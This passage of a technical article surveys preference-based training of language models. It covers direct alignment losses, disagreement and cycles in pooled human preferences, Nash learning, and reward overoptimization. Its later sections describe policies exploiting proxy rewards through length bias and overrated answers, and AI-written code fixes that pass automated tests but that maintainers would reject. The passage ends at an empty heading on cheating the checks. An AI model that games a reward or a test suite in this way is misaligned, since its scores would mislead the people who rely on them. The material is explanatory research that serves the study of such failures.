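Developers who train offline can choose from dozens of losses, many reported by their inventors to outperform DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compared eight of these losses under the same conditions. Each method started from a supervised model and trained on the same fixed pairs, with its own search over $\beta$ and the learning rate. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

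ORPO and a related method, ASFT, normally combine supervised and preference training and have no $\beta$. Both improved when supervised training became a separate first stage and $\beta$ was added. The separate stage raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. In a second setup, tuning $\beta$ added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

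The researchers then grouped the methods in two ways. One was the formula for a response's score, which can use the ratio to the reference model, as in DPO, or the odds of the response, as in ORPO. The other was whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. ORPO and ASFT show the second difference clearly because they use the same score $s$:

$$\text{ORPO: }-\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)-\beta s(y_l)\big)\qquad\text{ASFT: }-\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta s(y_l)\big)$$

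ORPO's preference loss asks only that the preferred response score higher than the rejected one. ASFT asks for a high score for the first and a low score for the second. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard after training on UltraFeedback, with margins of error of up to two points:

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
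| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so this result would happen by chance once in 70 times. The result was the same with Mistral 7B. With two Qwen models on mathematics problems, the pairwise methods matched or exceeded the pointwise ones. The score formula made no consistent difference.

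Once every method had equal tuning, most of the claimed improvements over DPO disappeared or fell within the margin of error. But some differences remained. With Mistral 7B, SimPO won 22.3% of Arena-Hard comparisons and IPO won 15.9%, although IPO was the best method on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length.

The advantage of pairwise losses also depended on the task. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter model won more than 90% of its comparisons after training with any method except ASFT (87.2%). APO-Zero, a pointwise method, had the highest win rate. On UltraFeedback, the same model showed no clear difference between pairwise and pointwise methods.

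Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pattern to prompt-specific bias, their term for the average score that a model gives to all responses to one prompt. Suppose the preferred response scores 5, the rejected one scores 3, and $\beta=1$. The order is already right, so the pairwise loss gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. But the pointwise loss pushes the rejected response down with a weight of 0.95 because its score is still well above zero. Pointwise training therefore lowers the scores for this prompt when it could be correcting pairs in the wrong order.

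According to this account, the wasted effort matters most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and can't fix the difficult pairs with either loss on very hard ones. Small controlled experiments support the mechanism, but the researchers identified the three levels of difficulty after seeing where the gaps appeared. A test on tasks whose difficulty was measured in advance would be more convincing.

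The study gives its pointwise losses the same binary pairs as DPO, so it doesn't compare preferences with scores. These losses treat every winner as good and every loser as bad, even when both answers are excellent. With real scores, a pointwise loss can use information about how good each response is. QRPO, for example, is pointwise and did at least as well as DPO in its own benchmarks. The study's results also apply only to offline training, so they are not evidence against PPO or GRPO.

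### What developers use

Published training recipes often combine the two routes. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training. In each round, Meta used a reward model to select good samples for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model with DPO on preference pairs, mostly from recent versions of the model. Meta also tried online algorithms such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and produced models that followed instructions better. Ivison and colleagues ranked the two methods in the opposite order, although Meta repeatedly collected new pairs, which gave DPO some of the benefits of online training.

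Scores play a larger role in training reasoning models. The 2025 report on Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training the largest models with GRPO on about 4,000 problems with checkable answers, then with broader reinforcement learning that used rules and reward models. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, from the same year, using tests where possible. For open-ended tasks, the model compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics, and the results served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

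Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, kept DPO as a stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Each preference pair contained a response from a strong model and one from a much weaker model. More supervised training on the strong model's responses made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it and gave reinforcement learning a better starting point.

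## People who disagree, and preferences that form cycles

Preference datasets pool judgments from many people, but the Bradley–Terry model assigns each response a single reward. If 60% of annotators choose the short answer to a prompt, that answer gets a slightly higher reward. The reward is the same whether everyone was nearly indifferent or 60% loved short answers and 40% hated them. Using a better optimizer or fresher samples would not determine whose preferences the reward describes.

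### What pooled comparisons measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and to datasets in which some responses appear more often than others. If $D(y')$ is the share of response $y'$ in the data, the Borda count is

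$$B(y)=\sum_{y'}D(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

The proof is short. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means

$$\sum_{y'}D(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=B(y)$$

The fitted rewards therefore predict each response's overall win rate correctly, even if they get individual pairings wrong. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher reward. In DPO the implicit reward replaces $r$, so the Borda count determines which responses gain the most probability relative to the reference model.

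A developer who wants to satisfy users on average would rank responses by their average reward across users. This ranking agrees with the one from pairwise comparisons if everyone has the same reward function, or if people's disagreements amount to similar random noise on every response. The rankings can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose including the information raises the reward by 10 points for the 20% of users who need it and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. The average reward rises by 1.2 points, but the response with the information loses 80% of comparisons against the one without it.

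### A reversal and a compromise

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons, but response 1 beats response 3 more often (57.5%) than response 2 does (52.0%). Response 1 therefore looks better the more often response 3 appears in the data.

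Suppose responses 1 and 2 are equally common. DPO ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the data, but ranks response 1 first when response 3 makes up 4%. The order switches at about 3.7%, even though users' preferences stay the same, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help. Gopalan and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when a weak policy could not express a single true reward. Here the policy can be any distribution, and the sensitivity arises because no single reward fits both types of user.

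The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Type B users like response 2 best and choose response 3 over response 1 only 73% of the time. If they chose response 3 in 90% of those comparisons, response 2 would come first even when response 3 makes up 4% of the data. But if they always chose it, response 3 would come first.

In another example, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths:

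| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so DPO ranks it first. This happens because the logistic function levels off. Type A's reward gap of 3 between long and medium produces a 95% preference, while type C's gap of 1 in the other direction still produces 73%. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model, a model trained with DPO would write a medium summary 36% of the time, while the optimal policy for the average reward would do so 1.8% of the time.

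Whether the compromise is a mistake depends on the goal. Medium summaries give everyone 1 point, but an even mix of short and long ones gives types A and B an average of 2 points and type C nothing. Shirali and colleagues use the average but acknowledge that how to weigh different people is a social and policy question.

These examples involve near-ties, so the researchers checked how often the problem could arise with real opinions. They estimated rewards for different groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The options were survey answers, and the researchers inferred the rewards from how many people chose each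 one, so the rates for chatbot responses could be quite different.

### What developers need to know about annotators

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the ranking by average reward, however many there are. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result, that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of annotator in a population, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

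The least demanding remedy requires only pairs of comparisons by the same person. A 50/50 split can mean that everyone is undecided or that half the population firmly holds each view. In the first case, a person who judges the same pair twice picks the same response half the time, and in the second, always. A model trained on linked comparisons can estimate this consistency without actual repeats, and from it the variance $V$ of the reward gap across users. The corrected version of DPO then approximates the pooled preference probability as

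$$P(y_2\succ y_1)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap in reward. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. In a simulation with three types of user, DPO favored a compromise, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward. A stronger correction than the theory prescribes worked even better, so the approximation is rough.

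An exact method requires every type of user to judge every pair, and it uses only the unanimous judgments. If $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer }y_2)}{P(\text{all prefer }y_1)}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u}$$

so unanimous judgments depend on the sum of the gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types. In the summary example, types A and C each prefer medium to short by 1 point and type B prefers short by 3, so the sum favors short by 1. The three types agree in only 9.4% of comparisons, but short wins 73% of those.

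This method would discard more than 90% of the comparisons between short and medium. Shirali and colleagues prove that discarding data like this is unavoidable for a broad class of direct losses. With more than three types of user, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

They also tested the method on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. However, they resampled the simulated choices for each pair until all three users agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

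Developers can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the rewards, relabeling the data and running DPO. They would need to know each annotator's type and assume that rewards are comparable between people. Under Bradley–Terry, however, decisive users count for more than hesitant ones with just as much at stake.

A developer who knows nothing about the annotators can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, including who the annotators are and what instructions they followed. In HH-RLHF, for example, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving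 harmful answers. A reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible rewards for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of this range penalizes those on which annotators' criteria conflict. With one version of the method, this ranking reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

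### When no score fits

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If the dataset has equal numbers of each comparison, every response wins 60% of the time against one of the others and 40% against the other. All three have the same Borda count, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal rewards and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. No set of scores can represent the cycle, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's.

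Majority preferences can form a cycle even if no individual is inconsistent. If 20% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 20% rank them B, C, A, another 20% rank them C, A, B, and the rest choose at random, then 60% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C, and 60% choose C over A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle.

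A fitted score can also pick the wrong winner when there is no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who agree on the order A, B, C but notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose they prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. Bradley–Terry ranks B first because B beats C so often, even though A beats both B and C.

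To represent such patterns, a preference model has to take both responses as input. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents one that gives each response a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. The model computes a preference score from the two vectors, and swapping the responses reverses its sign. This allows cycles, because if the vectors of three responses are drawn as arrows 120 degrees apart, each response can beat the next one clockwise.

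### Nash learning from human feedback

A preference model doesn't say which response is best, so training needs a new objective. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. This defines a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy.

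For the 60% cycle, let the policy choose the responses with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. A rival that always gives one response wins with probability

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A: }&0.5+0.1\,(p_B-p_C)\\
\text{B: }&0.5+0.1\,(p_C-p_A)\\
\text{C: }&0.5+0.1\,(p_A-p_B)
\end{aligned}$$

None of these can exceed 0.5, which requires $p_B\le p_C\le p_A\le p_B$, so all three probabilities must be one third. Every rival wins exactly half the time against this policy, whereas a policy that always answers A loses 60% of the time to one that always answers C.

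With equal rewards, RLHF would return the reference model, which matches the Nash policy if it is uniform. But suppose the dataset has twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. Bradley–Terry then gives A the highest reward, and with $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference model, RLHF and DPO would choose A about 61% of the time. The Nash policy still gives each response a probability of one third, because the preference model learns each pair's probability separately.

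Munos and colleagues train a preference model on comparisons and then tune the policy online, with a KL penalty. The policy and an opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is the estimated chance that people prefer its response. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. If the policy only played against itself, it could keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. The human feedback is still ordinal, but a response's reward now depends on the opponent.

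### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly pooled comparisons can serve users on average. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it returns, in the worst case. Each person's utility for a response is between 0 and 1, and people choose between $x$ and $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. A larger $b$ means more consistent choices. (The paper calls this number $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The table gives the distortion with unlimited data:

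| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Limited KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $b$ for large $b$; at most of order $b^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$ |
| Nash learning | $\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$ | Same formula |
| Best guarantee possible from one comparison per person | Same formula | Same formula |

With $b=5$, the formula gives 2.53, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average utility. For example, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from all others, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other response. The two groups' choices cancel out, so every comparison is a 50/50 split. A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but the anonymous data can't be used to tell A apart from the others.

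The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch like the one in the reversal example. Most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never gives. The rewards of the other responses depend mainly on how they compare with that one, and can rank a response that only a tiny minority likes above one with far higher average utility. It is an open question whether RLHF can perform this badly when the compared responses come from the reference model.

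Nash learning avoids this because its policy wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. This limits how far its average utility can fall below that policy's. The guarantee covers the population as a whole but not each group within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off of six overlapping groups was 1.28 with Nash learning, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees equally often. Their method also uses group membership, such as age or coffee expertise, to serve different people different mixes, and reduced the figure to 1.08.

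### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people rank many responses partly at random, the responses will almost certainly include a cycle, and a single response is unlikely to beat all the others. If one does, Nash learning without a KL penalty always chooses it, so cycles among the other responses don't affect the result.

Real votes look more orderly. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena and found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could represent it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. The excess is probably real, but it is small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible 1 bit. The votes also combine many prompts and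 voters, so they don't show how often people's preferences among answers to one prompt form a cycle.

Two other analyses of Chatbot Arena data, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) and *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), found a cycle among the same three weak models. In the second analysis, GPT-4 beat every other model, so the cycle would not have affected the choice of the best one.

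AI judges produce cycles too. When they compared long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these cycles are probably errors, since *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies the order in which a judge sees the answers as a key cause. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data pipeline that keeps the Bradley–Terry model and corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles. Changing these labels makes sense when they are mistakes, but it could also remove real disagreement between groups of people.

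### What Nash methods have gained

Munos and colleagues compared Nash methods with RLHF on summarization, using the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best of twelve variants won 59.8% of comparisons with RLHF, but only five won more than half. Picking the best of twelve tends to overstate the benefit, and the methods also relied on different learned models of people's preferences. The researchers say they did not intend the experiment to show that either approach is better. A review published in 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, still cites the 59.8% figure. It says the method's drawback is that solving a game is harder than maximizing a reward.

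*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that online IPO, a simpler method, is equivalent to a basic Nash method in which the policy plays against itself. Tang and colleagues' online policies, which outperformed offline IPO, were therefore trained with a kind of Nash learning, but that experiment didn't test whether the advantage was related to cycles. The 2025 study also found that self-play can be unstable, and proposes a more stable version.

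Nash methods that rely on the current policy for new samples can also miss good responses that the policy rarely generates. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this problem can get exponentially worse as the KL penalty shrinks. They address it by making the policy explore deliberately.

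## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Asking people to score every response during training would be too slow and expensive, even if they agreed about which answers are better. Developers use a substitute, such as a text metric, a reward model, a test suite or a rubric. Training raises the score it gives, but the answers improve only as long as higher scores go with better answers. That relationship can fail, as described by Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

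### Word overlap as a reward

ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, ranks whole summarization systems fairly well because averaging over many summaries cancels much of the error. But a reward has to score one response at a time. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compares ROUGE with human judgments of 2,500 individual summaries and finds that ROUGE can hardly identify the ones people like.

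Stiennon and colleagues tested how optimizing for ROUGE affects the quality of summaries. They sampled N summaries of each Reddit post, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and had people judge it. They then did the same using their learned reward models instead of ROUGE. As N grew, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

This test selected summaries without training a policy, so it doesn't show what PPO would learn from ROUGE. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* did train a policy, using a reward fitted to human ratings. Stiennon and colleagues report that people preferred that policy's summaries to those from a policy trained on ROUGE.

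ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a supervised model, but only about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback. The learned reward model still agreed with people on 62% of the latter pairs. One likely reason is that people already preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones, so similarity to the human-written ones no longer indicated quality.

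### Overoptimization

Training too heavily against a learned reward can also make answers worse. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. People compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

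It would take a great many human judgments to measure this effect precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI study, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score, either by training with PPO or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score follows

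$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, fitted separately for each method. A larger $a$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $b$ means that the proxy's errors take over sooner.

As an illustration, take best-of-$n$ sampling with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$. Its KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives:

| Responses sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
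|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

Choosing among 22,000 responses is then about as good as choosing among six. The whole gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak under this formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

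The KL penalty did not change the gold score that policies reached at a given divergence, so its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. Their curves also show how far a proxy departs from another reward model, which may differ from how far it departs from people. But the human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues collected show the same rise and fall.

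### Why the true quality falls

Random errors in the reward aren't enough to explain why answers get worse as the proxy score rises. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then favors high reward and high noise equally, so the true reward still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

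A reversal can happen when the reward greatly overrates a kind of answer that is rare at first. In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a prompt has a good answer, a mediocre one and a bad one, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 that the bad answer gets by mistake. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective gives these policies:

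| $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 53% | 44% | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The average reward rises with every row, while true quality peaks near $\beta=0.1$ and then falls sharply. A developer who checked the reward on the starting model's answers would see few problems, because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly and the bad answer appears only once in 50 samples. A better optimizer would not help, since each row already shows the exact optimum.

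### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, and the best achievable gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ grows roughly as

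$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Moving further from the starting model stops helping and risks overoptimization once the divergence $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Doubling $M$ raises that limit by only $\log 2$, or about 0.7. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would raise the best achievable gain by about 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then searched among as many as 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a curve proportional to $M$ and 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ without the square root. The test therefore confirms that returns diminish sharply but barely distinguishes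 between the two logarithmic shapes. Because the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and scored them with a model, it is not yet known whether the formula holds for trained policies and human judges.

### The same rise and fall in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and another direct method called SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

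Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell for all three methods. When $\beta$ was small, policies often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO, whose loss has a finite target, was less vulnerable, and the largest IPO model declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. A simple quadratic in $d$ also fitted them well, so the formula's fit is not evidence that the mechanism is the same.

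Newer experiments show similar declines. According to *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost most comparisons with its reference model by the second pass of DPO through the Reddit data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that for every base model tested, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose for a few passes and then dropped significantly.

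*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that RLHF policies find unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates, whereas DPO policies overfit their training data and generalize less well to test data.

Ordinary overfitting can't fully explain why DPO's answers get worse with further training. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that in experiments on HH-RLHF, DPO kept getting better at ranking pairs it had not trained on after its win rate had begun to fall. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the quality of its summaries. Xu and colleagues' example of an unseen response gaining probability shows how ranking can improve while answers get worse. A developer therefore can't use the loss or the ranking accuracy to decide when to stop training, and has to evaluate new responses.

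*Ultra-DPO* also describes a GRPO run in which the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout. Training may have stopped before the win rate peaked, so this result doesn't rule out a later decline. At low KL divergence, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO, so the better method in this experiment depended on how far training went.

### Length and style

Length is the best-documented reason a score rises without a matching gain in quality. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their largest reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summaries shorter, these rates were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

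The policies trained on these rewards wrote longer summaries. After controlling for length, people preferred the largest policy's summaries to the human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than before. Length also explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model.

DPO can also exaggerate length. Rafailov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that responses from DPO-trained models kept getting longer after win rates had stopped improving. In their own experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference model. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference model. A large $\beta$ therefore doesn't necessarily protect against length bias.

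Penalizing length during training improved length-corrected win rates, but the policies still overoptimized, possibly more severely than without the penalty. Length is therefore only one of the features a policy can exploit. The training signal also matters, as Matrenok and colleagues found a much weaker link between length and implicit reward in QRPO than in DPO.

Bias in the judge makes all of these curves harder to interpret. If GPT-4 gives long answers too much credit, a win rate can keep rising after people would have noticed the answers getting worse. Using human judges doesn't fully solve this, because length was also associated with much of the lawyers' apparent accuracy in *JudgmentBench*. The length correction in AlpacaEval 2 doesn't remove a preference for a confident tone or neat formatting.

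### Passing tests and writing useful code

A test suite scores an answer regardless of its length or who wrote it, but it checks only what the test writers thought to include. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, measured how much this leaves out on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects and uses automated tests to determine whether a proposed fix works.

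Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes that five AI models had written for 95 problems in three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent or changing standards.

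Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when automated tests did. Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

The models had no chance to revise their work, which human contributors normally do. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR does not regard the result as a limit on what the models can do. But a training reward based on these tests would treat a fix that a maintainer would accept and one they would reject as equally good.

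Maintainers also approved newer models' code more often than older models' code, so higher test scores had not necessarily stopped reflecting better code. The approval rate appeared to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

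### A harder measure of code quality

*Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, describes a benchmark that tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would accept a model's code. The benchmark combines tests with rubrics for qualities such as style, the scope of the change and how well the model tests its own code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

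Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October 2026, that emphasizes thoroughness more. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the model should fix it in both places. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the rubric items.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
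|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the release. The lower scores on version 2.0 are not by themselves a sign of overoptimization, because the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. The gaps between models are wider on version 2.0, though. SWE-2 is within five points of Opus 5.5 on the older version and almost 22 points behind on the newer one.

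The table also contains some evidence for reward-based training. Cognition made SWE-2 by applying further reinforcement learning to Kimi K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 scores 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0, so the gain carried over to the stricter standard. Since Cognition developed both the model and the benchmark, a similar result on an outside benchmark of accepted code would be stronger evidence.

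### Cheating on the checks

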